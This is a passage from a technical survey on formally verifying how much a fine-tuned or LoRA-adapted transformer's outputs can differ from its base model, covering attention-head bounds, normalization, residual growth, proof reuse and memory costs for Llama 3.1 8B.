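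| Classifier | Change per pixel | Certified by CROWN (%) | Certified with exact softmax step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 73.8 | 91.6 |
| Two digits, 16 patches | 0.03 | 20.3 | 77.8 |
| Two digits, 16 patches | 0.05 | 0.2 | 26.0 |
| Two digits, 49 patches | 0.03 | 46.5 | 92.5 |
| Ten digits, 16 patches | 0.02 | 3.3 | 12.9 |
| Ten types of clothing, full transformer block | 0.02 | 5.6 | 14.0 |

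The digit rows cover only images that the network classifies correctly. The clothing row covers all images, of which the network classifies 70.8 per cent correctly. It is based on the better of the two bounds for each possible wrong class.

The exact step helps most when the score intervals are wide. On one small attention block, it certified 62.5 per cent of the inputs, while a method that repeatedly splits the problem certified 50 per cent when allowed ten minutes per input. Across the selected blocks, the exact step took less than a tenth of a second per input, and the splitting method averaged more than four minutes. But α-CROWN, which tunes the slopes of its linear bounds, did better than the exact step on a block with a residual connection. The networks have a single block and no layer normalization.

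Rezazadeh and Davoodi list the remaining sources of slack. The score intervals don't account for how scores depend on one another and on the values. The worst case is also taken separately for each token's attention, and there may be no single input that produces all of these worst cases together.

Exact bounds on each model's output can still give a loose bound on the difference between the two models. In the example with values 1 and −1, Vertex-Softmax gives the exact range of −0.76 to 0.76 for each model, but subtracting these ranges still gives a bound of 1.52. To get a tight bound, Vertex-Softmax would have to optimize both outputs together, over the base scores and the score changes. If the base scores are fixed, the base output is constant, so the difference is still largest when each score change is at an end of its interval. The same argument fails for the base scores, because the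 difference between two weighted averages can rise and then fall as one score grows.

For instance, suppose the second token's base score is 0, the first token's is between −1 and 1, h = 0.1, and the values are 1 and −1. At the ends of the interval, the output can change by at most 0.082. When the first score is −0.1, the output can change by 0.0999. A tool that checked only the ends would wrongly report 0.082 as a proven bound. The tool must either search the interior or use the tanh bound, which covers every base score.

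### Conic certification of one head

Rezazadeh and Davoodi compute their score intervals with CROWN, which bounds the products of queries and keys only approximately. Ataei shows that these products make certifying a head hard. Finding the head's largest output is NP-hard (at least as hard as the logic problems in the first section) even with two tokens, if the query and a key both vary in boxes. When the score can vary by a moderate amount, between 1.12 and 2, no fast method can even get within 0.5 per cent of the output's range, unless P = NP. Comparing two arbitrary heads is no easier, because if one head always outputs zero, the difference is the other head's output. But as with ReLU networks, this doesn't rule out fast methods for near-copies.

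If the query is fixed, the problem becomes easy. The output exceeds a number λ exactly when

Σ exp(aᵢ) (vᵢ − λ) > 0,

where aᵢ is token i's score and vᵢ its value along the direction of interest. Each term depends on one token only, so the tool can maximize each separately and add the results. It then searches for the λ at which the sum is zero, which is the exact worst case. The same approach is exact when each token comes from a list of alternatives, such as synonyms, for any query.

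For a varying query, Ataei constructs two certificates. The simpler one uses score intervals to bound the attention weights, then puts as much weight as those bounds permit on the tokens with the highest values. It is fast, but it treats where the head attends and what it reads as unrelated. The tighter one avoids this by giving each product of two varying quantities its own variable and collecting these variables in a matrix. The matrix must satisfy conditions that every real input satisfies. A solver for conic programs, a class of optimization problems that computers handle efficiently, then finds the largest output these conditions allow.

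Halving the input changes roughly halves the simpler certificate's error and quarters the conic certificate's error. The output change also halves, so the conic certificate becomes nearly exact for small changes, while the simpler one keeps overestimating by a similar proportion.

Ataei tested them on all 144 heads of GPT-2 small with five short prompts. After layer normalization, each token vector a head reads could move by a given fraction of its length. A gap in the table is the bound minus the worst case, divided by how far the output can move. When the query varies, the worst case is the highest output a search found, so the true gaps may be slightly smaller. All figures are medians.

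| Query | Allowed token change | Intervals | CROWN | α-CROWN | Simple certificate | Conic certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 5.7 | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.172 | 0.0039 |
| Fixed | 1% | 11.2 | 0.113 | 0.090 | 0.193 | 0.022 |
| Varying | 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.205 | 0.0093 |
| Varying | 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.636 | 0.527 | 0.233 | 0.048 |
| Varying | 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.269 | 0.098 |

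The conic certificate was tighter than CROWN and α-CROWN in all 5,760 comparisons. With a fixed query, CROWN's gap was typically 4 to 5 times the conic certificate's. With a varying query, the ratio grew from about 8 at the smallest weight change to 22 at 1 per cent, where CROWN overestimates the output by about twice the output's whole range of movement. Ataei attributes this to CROWN replacing each operation with its own linear bounds, so that every operation contributes its own worst case even if no single input reaches all of them. Tuning the slopes, as α-CROWN does, doesn't remove this excess.

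For a varying query, the conic certificate takes a median of 22 seconds per case, while CROWN takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds. The main runs used query positions that attend to at most 13 tokens, and the time rose from 22 seconds with five tokens to 382 seconds with 13. Ataei describes a sparser version that should scale linearly with the number of tokens, but didn't measure how much precision it loses.

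The GPT-2 tests also indicate how large h might be in a trained model. When the tokens may move by 0.1 per cent of their length, the proven limits allow some token's attention weight to vary by a factor of 1.3 in the median case. At 1 per cent, the factor is 14. These factors are upper limits, not observed changes. However, a weight update in earlier layers also moves the tokens that a later head receives. If it moves them by 1 per cent, a verifier relying on these limits could not show that the change in the attention weights is small.

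### What the conic method would need for two models

Ataei's method handles one head with fixed weights. To bound the difference between the updated output and the base output, the conic program would need one matrix containing both models' attention weights and the token changes they share. The objective would be this difference, which is linear in the matrix entries because the values are affine in the tokens.

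That wouldn't be enough, because the program approximates softmax separately for each model. It could assign two identical heads different attention weights that both satisfy its conditions, and so report a difference that doesn't exist. ReluVal and DeepPoly had the same problem with two copies of a ReLU network.

A constraint linking the two sets of weights would fix this. If no score changes by more than h, softmax guarantees that

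e^−2h pᵢ ≤ pᵢ′ ≤ e^2h pᵢ

for every token. These conditions are linear in the weights, so they fit into a conic program. At h = 0.1 they let each weight change by up to 22 per cent, and at h = 0 they force the two sets of weights to be equal. A similar link would be needed for the products of weights and token changes. Nobody appears to have tested such a program, so how much precision it would gain is unknown.

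The exact method for fixed queries doesn't carry over either. It treats each token separately, but checking whether the difference between two weighted averages exceeds λ requires multiplying out two denominators, which produces products of terms from different tokens. A fixed query still removes the hardest part of the score change in the first layer. Because q and q′ are then constant, the score change is an affine function of the key's token, and a verifier can find its exact range over a box or a ball.

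### The missing verifier

No published tool appears to track the difference between two attention heads layer by layer, as VeryDiff does for ReLU networks. The nearest result is a formula in *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026), a theoretical paper on quantized networks. It compares a head with its quantized version and bounds the error of the output by

η_V + B_V η_S,

where η_V and η_S bound the errors in the values and the scores, and B_V is the largest length of a value vector. This is the bound derived above in a slightly looser form, since tanh(h/2) is at most h/2 and two values can differ by at most 2B_V. It takes limits on the size of queries, keys and values as given, so a tool would still have to prove them for a particular model and input region.

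Other recent work verifies different properties of related models. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) gives cryptographic proofs that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted one only by a weight change of limited size, rank or number of changed entries, without revealing the weights. Such a proof could show an auditor that an update is small, but a small weight change can still change a head's output a lot, as the example with c = 100 shows. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) checks whether two programs that run the same language model compute the same function. It targets software bugs, and some of its rules have passed only randomized tests, so it can wrongly report that two programs are equivalent.

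For a single head, most of the missing tool would follow existing methods. When a zonotope multiplies two varying quantities, it adds an error of at most the product of the amounts by which they vary. In the example with one-number queries and keys, that error is 1 for a score. The score change consists of two products, each with one factor that varies by only 0.05, so its total error is at most 0.1.

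The softmax step would need new work. The tanh bound gives only an interval for the change in the attention weights and discards how that change depends on the tokens, much as DiffRNN's intervals do for sigmoid and tanh. If a later layer combines several heads, the errors in their bounds therefore can't cancel. NeuroDiff addressed the same weakness for ReLU by replacing intervals with linear bounds. An equivalent for softmax would have to bound the change in each attention weight by a linear function of all the score changes, with an error that disappears when the two models are identical.

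## A whole small transformer: normalization, residual connections and depth

The bounds for one attention head start from a given difference between the two models' token vectors. In a whole transformer, a verifier has to derive that difference from everything before the head. The difference rule covers the affine maps, and earlier sections covered attention and the feed-forward parts. Normalization needs its own rule because it divides by a quantity that depends on the input.

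### The difference across a normalization

After subtracting the mean of a token's d entries, layer normalization divides by a scale s, the square root of the average squared entry, with a small constant added under the root so that s is never zero. RMSNorm, which many recent language models use, leaves out the subtraction. Let x be one entry just before the division in the base model, and s the base model's scale. A prime marks the same quantities in the updated model. The difference, again the updated value minus the base value, is

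x′/s′ − x/s = (x′ − x)/s′ − x(s′ − s)/(s s′).

Adding and subtracting x/s′ on the left-hand side gives this formula, which is exact for both normalizations. The entry term, (x′ − x)/s′, comes from the change in the entry. The scale term, x(s′ − s)/(s s′), arises because the update also changes the number that divides the whole vector. The ordinary difference rule handles the learned multiplication that follows and, in layer normalization, the learned shift.

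Suppose an update moves every entry of the incoming vector by at most 0.01. Then x′ − x is at most 0.01 in RMSNorm, but it can be almost twice that in layer normalization, because an entry may rise while the mean falls. The scale changes by at most 0.01 in both, because it is proportional to the length of a vector, and the lengths of two vectors never differ by more than the length of their difference.

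Suppose a verifier has proved that both scales are at least m. Then the entry term is at most |x′ − x|/m, and the scale term is at most |x| |s′ − s|/m². For RMSNorm with entries between −3 and 3, if m is 1, the entry term is at most 0.01 and the scale term at most 0.03, a total of 0.04. If m is only 0.1, the same weight update gives an entry bound 10 times larger, 0.1, and a scale bound 100 times larger, 3, for a total of 3.1.

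The factor of 100 is an upper limit because x/s can't be arbitrarily large. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves that none of a token's d entries exceeds √(d − 1) in size after the division in layer normalization. The entries sum to zero, so if one is z, the others sum to −z and their squares sum to at least z²/(d − 1). All d squares together sum to at most d. For RMSNorm the limit is √d. The scale term is therefore also at most √d |s′ − s|/m, which grows only tenfold when m falls from 1 to 0.1. With 8 entries per token, this lowers the bound from 3 to 0.28. At GPT-2 small's width of 768, the bound is 2.8, barely an improvement.

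Bounding the two terms separately also misses the cancellation between them. If an update multiplies a whole vector by 1.01, the entry term and the scale term cancel almost completely, so normalization removes nearly all of the change. For an entry three times as large as the scale, a verifier that adds the sizes of the two terms gets about 0.06 instead of nearly zero. The verifier could avoid this by replacing s′ − s with an equal expression, the average of (x′ − x)(x′ + x) over all entries, divided by s + s′. The change in the scale then depends on the same differences as the entry term, so symbolic bounds can partly cancel.

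### Finding a minimum for the scale

When the entries of a token's vector are nearly equal, the scale really is small. Layer normalization then subtracts almost everything and magnifies what remains, including any difference between the two models. No verifier can remove this effect, but the proven minimum of the scale can also be low because the bounds are loose.

Suppose RMSNorm is applied to a vector with entries t and 1 − t, where t lies between 0 and 1. Each entry can be zero, so intervals can't rule out both being zero at once. The only lower bound m left for the denominator is the square root of the small constant. Zhang and colleagues give 0.00001 as the constant's typical value for layer normalization, which puts m at about 0.003. The bound on the entry term is then 316 times as large as it would be with m = 1, and the bound on the scale term is 100,000 times as large.

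The two entries are never zero together, and the true minimum of the scale is 0.5, at t = 0.5. A verifier that tracks how both entries depend on t can prove this. Since t² ≥ t − 0.25 and (1 − t)² ≥ 0.75 − t, the two squares sum to at least 0.5, so their average is at least 0.25 and the scale is at least 0.5.

Normalization also makes part of the verifier's work easier, because the limit of √(d − 1) holds for every input, however loose the earlier bounds were. Bounding the change in attention's output requires a range for its inputs, and the limit provides one. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on a toy transformer with two layers and 8 entries per token. In the largest region they tested, the output bound was 4,481 wide without any such limit and 8.3 wide with it.

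However, because of this limit, a verifier can report a finite bound even when its analysis of the rest of the model is very loose. On a model with 128 entries per token, Zhang and colleagues' bound was about 234 wide whether each input entry could move by 0.01 or by 0.1, so it probably came from the normalization limit alone. The limit also gives only a loose bound on the difference between two models. At width 768, two entries that each lie between −27.7 and 27.7 can differ by 55, and a verifier using only this limit would report that bound even for two identical models.

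### Residual connections and growth with depth

Since a residual connection passes on a part's input x plus its output F(x), the new difference between the models is the old difference plus the change in F's output. This addition is exact. Suppose that a difference of size D in the input changes F's output by at most cD, and that the weight changes inside the part contribute at most w. The new difference is then at most

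(1 + c) D + w.

The attention and feed-forward parts of a transformer layer, or block, do this in turn, which gives a growth factor for the whole block. After 32 blocks, a difference that enters the first block is about 21 times as large if the factor is 1.1, and about 430,000 times as large if it is 1.5. A fine-tune usually changes the weights in many blocks, so new differences enter along the way. If each of the 32 blocks contributes 0.001, the final bound is 0.2 for a factor of 1.1 and 863 for a factor of 1.5, compared with 0.032 if there were no growth.

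The proven minimum m of the scale s also affects this growth. GPT-2 normalizes a vector at the entrance to each part, so calculating the sensitivity c involves dividing by s. If c is 0.1 when m is 1, lowering m to 0.1 raises c to at least 1. The growth factor then rises from 1.1 to at least 2, and 2 to the power of 32 is more than four billion. BERT is an earlier transformer used mainly for classifying text. It normalizes after the addition, so the division also applies to the difference that the residual connection carries past the part.

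Some of this growth is real, because a transformer can magnify a small difference from block to block, and the rest comes from loose bounds. Suppose a part computes −0.5x. The residual connection adds x, which leaves 0.5x, so each such part halves the difference. A verifier that tracks only sizes adds 0.5 to 1 and multiplies its bound by 1.5. After 32 parts, the true difference is less than a billionth of its original size, while the bound is about 430,000 times the original. A symbolic bound avoids this error because it combines x and −0.5x before measuring the result.

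We can estimate the real part of the growth by running both models on many inputs and measuring the difference after every block. No sound verifier can prove a bound smaller than the growth measured in any of these runs. The proven growth exceeds the measured growth partly because the bounds are loose, but perhaps also because some untested inputs produce larger differences.

Zhang and colleagues make this kind of comparison for one model, a toy transformer with four layers and 32 input numbers. They approximated the first layers by a linear function of the input and bounded the error. A formula that multiplies together the layers' worst-case sensitivities gave bounds of 1.15 after one layer, 10.7 after two and 125 after three. Their estimates from 30 sampled inputs, raised by half for safety, were 0.0046, 0.013 and 0.061. The bound grew about tenfold per layer and the estimate about three-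 to fivefold, so even in this small model, a good part of the bound's growth seems to come from growth in the error itself. But after three layers, the bound was about 2,000 times the estimate.

A single growth factor also understates how much bounds widen. In another of their toy models, the first attention layer widened the bounds nearly eightfold, from 0.10 to 0.78. After normalization and the feed-forward part, the width was 0.29, and the second attention layer then widened the bounds 23-fold, to 6.64. Attention widens bounds by a larger factor when the incoming bounds are wider, because scores are products of queries and keys, and softmax is exponential in the scores.

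### What verifiers have proved about single transformers

A differential verifier needs ranges for the activations of at least one model and a proven minimum for the scales of both. It has to get these from methods that bound one transformer at a time, so the model sizes those methods can handle limit what it can do. Most of these methods prove robustness around one chosen input.

*Robustness Verification for Transformers* (2020) introduced the first method for verifying transformers. The method bounds every product of two varying numbers with planes above and below it. DeepT (2021) uses a form of zonotope instead. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that DeepT runs considerably faster than the 2020 method but doesn't prove more. GenBaB, the verifier that handles small LSTMs and small vision transformers, splits the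 range of a nonlinear operation and bounds each piece separately.

Two papers from 2026 improve the 2020 planes in almost the same way. If x lies between l and u, and y between l′ and u′, then (x − l)(y − l′) is never negative, and multiplying it out gives a plane below the product xy. Multiplying out (u − x)(u′ − y) gives a second plane below xy. The 2020 method always uses the first plane. For x and y between 0 and 1, the first plane is 0 everywhere and the second is x + y − 1. At x = y = 0.9, where xy = 0.81, the planes give 0 and 0.8. At x = y = 0.1, where xy = 0.01, they give 0 and −0.8.

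Any weighted average of the two planes is also a valid lower bound. Huang and colleagues show that all these averages have the same mean gap to the true product, so the mean gap can't be used to choose between them. The gap near the worst input for the property matters instead. Their verifier therefore adjusts the weights by gradient descent for each property, and Liu and colleagues do the same. Liu and colleagues derive these averages by writing the higher of the two planes with a ReLU and applying known linear bounds for ReLU. They also offer a quick rule that picks one plane for each product.

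Both papers test classifiers that label a sentence positive or negative. In the main tests, one word's vector may move within a ball, and the result is the largest radius at which the verifier proves that the label stays the same. Neither paper reports a success rate at a fixed radius.

| | Huang and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 1 to 3 | 1, 2, 3 and 6, plus TinyBERT with 4 |
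| Width | 256 | 512; TinyBERT 312 |
| Words that vary | 1 in the main tests, 2 in others | 1 |
| Tests per model | 50 or 60 | 140 |
| Gain in radius over the 2020 planes | up to 10% on average | up to 3.6-fold on single tests |
| Time | up to 100 seconds per query, against 21 | up to 16 minutes per test, against 11 seconds |

The two gains are hard to compare because one is an average and the other a maximum. Both grow with depth in most tests, and for one-layer models the new planes hardly help on one of the two datasets. Huang and colleagues claim in their introduction that their method verifies 85 per cent of the instances that existing methods can't. Their experiments support only the weaker claim that it certifies a larger radius on more than 85 per cent of instances.

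In Huang and colleagues' tests on restaurant and business reviews, the average certified radius, measured as the Euclidean distance a word could move, fell from 0.32 with one layer to 0.22 with two and 0.14 with three. Deeper models may be easier to fool, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the drop comes from real sensitivity and how much from looser bounds.

In Liu and colleagues' models with one to six layers, the normalization subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the scale. The models still reach about 82 to 83 per cent accuracy on film reviews and 91 per cent on the other reviews. But leaving out the division removes the hardest part of normalization, because the scale term vanishes and m no longer matters. Most language models do divide, so a differential verifier for them can't rely on these results for its growth factors.

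The main tests also change only one word. Huang and colleagues ran some tests with two, but none with more than three, because the certified radii would become too small to compare methods. They note that from the second layer on, attention spreads even a one-word change to every position. A weight update usually changes every token's vector in the first layer it affects, so a differential verifier must handle the harder case, with changes at every position, from the start.

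### Certified mechanistic interpretability

Zhang and colleagues keep the division and reach much larger models. They start from mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a model by finding out what its internal parts do. Researchers in this field often study a part on individual inputs and may see, for example, that an attention head attends most to an earlier copy of the current word. Zhang and colleagues try to certify that such an observation holds for every input close to the one examined. Besides checking which token gets the most attention, they bound the total attention weight on chosen tokens and the spread of the weights.

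The method uses constrained polynomial zonotopes. Unlike an ordinary zonotope, a polynomial zonotope may scale a generator by a product of scaling numbers, such as e₁e₂, so it can represent the product of a query and a key exactly. The constraints are equations that the scaling numbers must satisfy, for instance that attention weights add up to one. To certify which token gets the most attention, the method compares the scores before softmax, because softmax preserves their order.

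Applying this layer by layer fails quickly because each layer adds generators, and the next attention layer multiplies them. On the four-layer toy model, it certified the most-attended token for 12.5 per cent of the queries in the third layer and none in the fourth. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat all the layers before the head as one function. They approximate it linearly, using its slope at the original input, and add a remainder for the error. This raised the rates to 95 per cent in the third layer and 85 per cent in the fourth.

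The result is a proof only if the remainder is rigorously bounded. A formula can do this, but it gave the bounds of 1.15, 10.7 and 125 mentioned above, which are too loose to certify anything useful. Zhang and colleagues instead sample points in the region, take the largest error estimate and multiply it by a safety factor. The sampled maximum can be too low, so their certificates for deeper layers are strong evidence but not proofs. They call all their certified results sound, partly because the formula could replace the estimate, but the reported rates use the estimate.

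In Zhang and colleagues' own tests with a safety factor of 1.5, an attack changed GPT-2's prediction on two inputs that the method had certified. They then raised the factor to 2, and their attacks found no false certificates on BERT-tiny or GPT-2. On the toy model, the method certified 85 per cent of 40 queries in the fourth layer, although an attack had already refuted 20 per cent. If both figures cover the same queries, at least two of those certificates are false.

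In the table below, every entry of every token's vector may change by up to the stated amount. The toy model takes four tokens as input, and the others take eight. The column "not refuted" gives the share of cases in which random sampling and a targeted search found no violation, which is the most that a sound method could certify. CROWN is the linear bound propagation method from the previous section. All models keep full layer normalization.

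| Model | Property | Width | Change per entry | Certified (%) | Not refuted (%) | CROWN (%) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, 2 layers | Most-attended token, 1st layer | 8 | 0.02 | 85.0 | 85.0 | 72.5 | None needed |
| GPT-2 small | Most-attended token, 1st layer | 768 | 0.001 | 70.2 | 72.7 | 43.5 | None needed |
| BERT-tiny | Most-attended token, 2nd layer | 128 | 0.002 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 51.2 | Sampled |
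| GPT-2 small | Most-attended token, 2nd layer | 768 | 0.001 | 47.9 | 78.1 | 0.2 | Sampled |
| GPT-2 medium | Most-attended token, 2nd layer | 1,024 | 0.0005 | 41.1 | 90.9 | 0.8 | Sampled |
| BERT-tiny, both layers | Predicted class | 128 | 0.002 | 95.0 | 98.0 | – | Sampled |
| GPT-2 small, all 12 layers | Next token | 768 | 0.002 | 40.0 | 90.0 | – | Sampled |

The method needs no remainder in the first layer, where it certifies nearly everything that the attacks fail to refute. In GPT-2's second layer, it certifies 30 percentage points less than that. Zhang and colleagues attribute this gap to keeping only 128 of the 6,144 columns of the slope matrix and treating the rest as error. For GPT-2 medium, one sample takes about 45 minutes.

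To certify GPT-2's next token, they compare the predicted token with the 19 next most likely ones and use a cruder bound for the remaining 50,237. At a change of 0.002, the comparison with the likely tokens succeeds on 90 per cent of the inputs, so the cruder bound causes most of the failures. At a change of 0.001, the method certifies 92 per cent of the inputs.

The regions are so small that none in the table contains a different text. Zhang and colleagues calculate that changes of 0.001 to 0.002 are 3 to 7 per cent of the distance to the nearest other token. The certificates therefore don't cover reworded prompts. For the first layer of BERT-tiny, Zhang and colleagues also tried regions that enclose five paraphrases of a sentence and are up to 3,500 times as wide. The method still certified the most-attended token in 43 to 57 per cent of cases for one head and 0 to 57 per cent for the other,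 depending on the set of paraphrases.

The certificates can nonetheless correct an interpretation. Earlier researchers had classed two first-layer heads of GPT-2 small as duplicate-token heads, which attend to an earlier copy of the current word. Zhang and colleagues checked both on 60 sentences with a repeated name. When each entry could move by 0.0005, they certified the behaviour of one head on all 60 sentences and that of the other on only one sentence. At 0.002 they certified the behaviour of neither head. Because this is the first layer, the results don't depend on sampling.

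They also used the certificates to choose which of two heads to prune in toy models. Accuracy under attack averaged 84.5 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent when they pruned the head with the smaller gradient. These results don't prove anything about the agreement between the pruned model and its original.

A differential verifier could use the same approach on f′(x) − f(x), where f is the base model and f′ the updated one. Running both models at the centre of the region gives the exact difference there, and the difference between their slopes shows how it changes nearby. Both differences are zero for identical models. But bounding the remainder separately for each model and adding the results gives a positive bound even for identical models, which would be about 250 after three layers in the four-layer toy model. A useful method would have to bound how much the two remainders differ, perhaps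 layer by layer as in VeryDiff.

### Reusing an old proof after a weight change

If someone has already verified a property of the base model, verifying it from scratch for the updated model repeats much of the work. FANC and IVAN try to avoid this. FANC stores templates, which are sets of activations at an intermediate layer from which the rest of the network provably gives the right answer. If the updated model's activations for an input region fall inside a template and the later layers are unchanged, the proof is finished. If the later layers also changed, the verifier has to prove the template again, perhaps after adjusting it. IVAN starts the new search from the old proof's tree of case splits, so it doesn't have to rediscover which splits help.

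Reuse doesn't always save time, even when the weights stay the same. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) applied templates to many queries about one ReLU image classifier at a time. Suppose a network has seven layers, the template sits after the second, and 80 per cent of the queries fall inside it. If each layer takes equal work, the verifier skips 80 per cent of five sevenths of the total, or 57 per cent, but it also spends time building and checking templates.

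Templates fail when different queries make different neurons unstable. A template that covers all the queries must treat all these neurons as unstable, which makes its bounds too loose to prove anything. The usual policy places one template at each of two fixed layers. On several networks, almost no query fell inside a template under this policy, and it slowed verification by up to 14 per cent. Das and colleagues built a tool that tests 200 sample queries first, then chooses the layers or switches templates off. It was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed policy on average, and at best about twice as fast as verification without templates.

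Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) reuse a different part of a proof in *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*. When a verifier splits ReLU neurons into on and off cases, it finds combinations of these cases that can't lead to a violation. They prove that these combinations can still be ruled out if a later query about the same network has a smaller input region or a stricter definition of a violation. Reusing them made verification up to 1.9 times as fast.

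This guarantee doesn't cover a weight change. Suppose a neuron receives x − 1.001, where x is at most 1. It is always off, so the verifier may exclude every case where it is on. If an update changes 1.001 to 0.999, the neuron switches on for x above 0.999, and a verifier that kept the old exclusion could miss a real violation. The verifier could recheck each old combination before using it, but this saves less time than reusing them unchecked.

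All these methods need a finished proof for the base model, and for transformers such proofs exist only for small models and very small input regions. Reuse also makes a proof faster without necessarily tightening its bounds, so it doesn't help if the base proof failed because its bounds were too loose.

Differential bounds can also transfer a proof from the base model to the updated one. If a verifier has shown that the base model's highest output leads every other output by at least 2ε throughout a region, epsilon-equivalence guarantees that the updated model chooses the same class there. This too requires a proof about the base model, whereas proving epsilon-equivalence itself requires only ranges for the activations and a minimum for the normalization scales.

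## An eight-billion-parameter language model with a LoRA adapter

The largest model in the previous section, GPT-2 medium, represents each token with 1,024 numbers. LoRA users mostly work with wider and deeper models. Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, released in July 2024, is a typical example that is old but has public weights and layer sizes.

The model has about eight billion parameters in 32 layers. Each token's vector has 4,096 entries, and each feed-forward part has 14,336 hidden units. Each attention part has 32 query heads with 128 entries per query, so a layer's query matrix is 4,096 by 4,096. Keys and values have 8 heads, each shared by four query heads (grouped-query attention), so the value matrix has 1,024 rows and 4,096 columns.

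Suppose an engineer trains a rank-16 adapter on the query and value matrices. Each weight change is ΔW = sBA, where A has 16 rows, B has 16 columns and s is a fixed scale, usually a setting α divided by the rank. *Accidental Vulnerability* (Pandey, Simko and colleagues, 2025) used rank 16 and α = 32 on the instruction-tuned version of this model, so s was 2. The adapter has 131,072 parameters for each query matrix and 81,920 for each value matrix. The total is 6.8 million, less than 0.1 per cent of the model's parameters.

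### From sixteen directions to all of them

In the first layer, both models receive the same token vectors x, because LoRA leaves the embedding table frozen. The query therefore changes by sBAx. Since Ax has only 16 entries, this change is a linear combination of the 16 columns of B for any token in any text. *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization* (2026) states the same fact in terms of singular values, the factors by which a matrix stretches vectors along its main directions. A LoRA update of rank r has at most r nonzero singular values.

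A verifier gains two things from this. To push one generator through the weight change of a query matrix, it can multiply by A and then by B, which takes 131,072 multiplications instead of 16.8 million. It can also bound the 16 entries of Ax and treat them as the only source of the query change, so 100 tokens need just 1,600 generators for it. The adapter doesn't touch the keys either, which removes one of the two terms from the first layer's score changes. (Llama rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, but rotation changes neither the length of a vector nor the number of directions.)

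The rest of the layer undoes most of this. Each head averages the value changes with its own attention weights, so its result still lies in 16 directions. But the 32 heads weight the tokens differently, so together their results can span up to 512 directions. The change in the attention weights spreads the difference further because it multiplies the full values, not only their changes. Across different texts, it can move a head's output in any of its 128 directions, and so the output of the whole attention part in any of 4,096.

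The activation function in the feed-forward part has a similar effect. Suppose an update always adds 0.1 to both entries of a vector, a change along (1, 1). If the entries are 1 and −1, the change after ReLU is (0.1, 0). If they are −1 and 1, it is (0, 0.1). The change after ReLU can therefore point in different directions depending on the input. Llama uses SiLU, a smooth relative of ReLU whose slope varies with the input. For a single text and a tiny update, the change after SiLU still lies close to a few directions, but these directions differ from text to text, and a verifier has to cover every input in its region.

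From the second layer on, the term Q(x′ − x) multiplies this spread-out difference by the full query matrix. The key matrices have no adapter, but their inputs differ too. Low rank reduces the computation needed for the new difference that each layer adds, but not for the difference passed on from earlier layers.

### Few parameters, large norm

How far an update can move a vector depends on the update's spectral norm, not its number of parameters. The spectral norm is a matrix's largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any vector. Multiplying B by 10 makes the update's spectral norm ten times as large without changing its rank or number of parameters.

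For a given total size, low rank even tends to raise the spectral norm. The usual measure of total size is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries or, equivalently, of the squared singular values. If every entry of a change to a query matrix has absolute value 0.001, the Frobenius norm is about 4.1, whatever the signs. With random signs, the change spreads over thousands of singular values, and its spectral norm is about 0.13. With all signs positive, the change has rank one, and its spectral norm equals its Frobenius norm of 4.1, about 32 times as large. For a rank-16 change, the spectral norm is always at least a quarter of the Frobenius norm.

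Ordinary LoRA training doesn't keep the norm small. *CRMA* (2026) notes that LoRA places no constraint on singular values during training, and neither do its variants QLoRA, which works on quantized base models, and PiSSA, which starts the adapter from the main directions of the pretrained weights. *Can Spectral-Clipping Enable Better Learning While Forgetting Less for Low-Rank Adaptation?* (2026) tracked the spectral norm of the update while fine-tuning RoBERTa-base, an older BERT-like language model. The norm tended to grow under LoRA and its variants, but stayed smaller under the paper's own method, which restricts the range of the singular values.

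Other measurements are less informative about the spectral norm. *Memorization* (2025) multiplied out the adapters of a fine-tuned Llama model and compared each entry of the update with the original weight. Nearly all the relative changes were small, and a few were significant. But small entries can add up to a large spectral norm, as the example with 0.001 shows. Pandey and colleagues plotted the Frobenius norms of A and B, which rose most clearly in layers 17, 24 and 31, especially after training on harmful data. The product of those two norms is an upper bound on the norm of BA, but BA can be much smaller if B nearly cancels the directions that A produces.

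These papers show trends, but a verifier needs the norm of each of the 64 weight changes in the adapter it is checking. It can find these norms exactly with little computation, because the nonzero singular values of a rank-16 product are those of a 16-by-16 matrix derived from the two factors.

### The memory that differential zonotopes would need

VeryDiff tracks differences with zonotopes, and every operation it can't represent exactly adds a generator. The figures below are rough estimates from Llama's layer sizes, because nobody appears to have run such a tool on a model this large.

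With an input of 100 tokens and one generator for each feed-forward unit at each token, the 32 layers need 32 × 100 × 14,336, or about 46 million, generators. Every unit needs a generator because SiLU has no straight pieces. After the last layer, the zonotope describes 100 × 4,096 = 409,600 numbers, each with a coefficient for every generator. The matrix of coefficients has about 18.8 trillion entries and takes 75 terabytes in 32-bit numbers, while the model's own weights take about 16 gigabytes in 16-bit numbers. Meta trained the model on processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and holding the matrix would take about 940 of them.

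A token in Llama attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so an error at a late token can't affect an early one. About half the matrix is therefore zero and doesn't need to be stored, so 38 terabytes would be enough.

But one generator per feed-forward unit is an undercount. Llama's feed-forward part multiplies each SiLU output by a second number computed from the same token, and this product needs a generator too. So do the normalization and the operations in attention:

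| Operation | Generators over 32 layers (millions) |
|---|---|
| SiLU in the feed-forward parts | 45.9 |
| Products in the feed-forward parts | 45.9 |
| Division in the normalizations | 26.2 |
| Weighted sums of values | 13.1 |
| Attention scores | 5.2 |
| Softmax weights | 5.2 |
| Total | 141.4 |

The differential zonotope of Teuber and colleagues also stores the error generators of both models in addition to its own. If every operation adds one generator of each of these three kinds, the differential zonotope after the last layer takes roughly 350 terabytes, even if the half that is zero is not stored.

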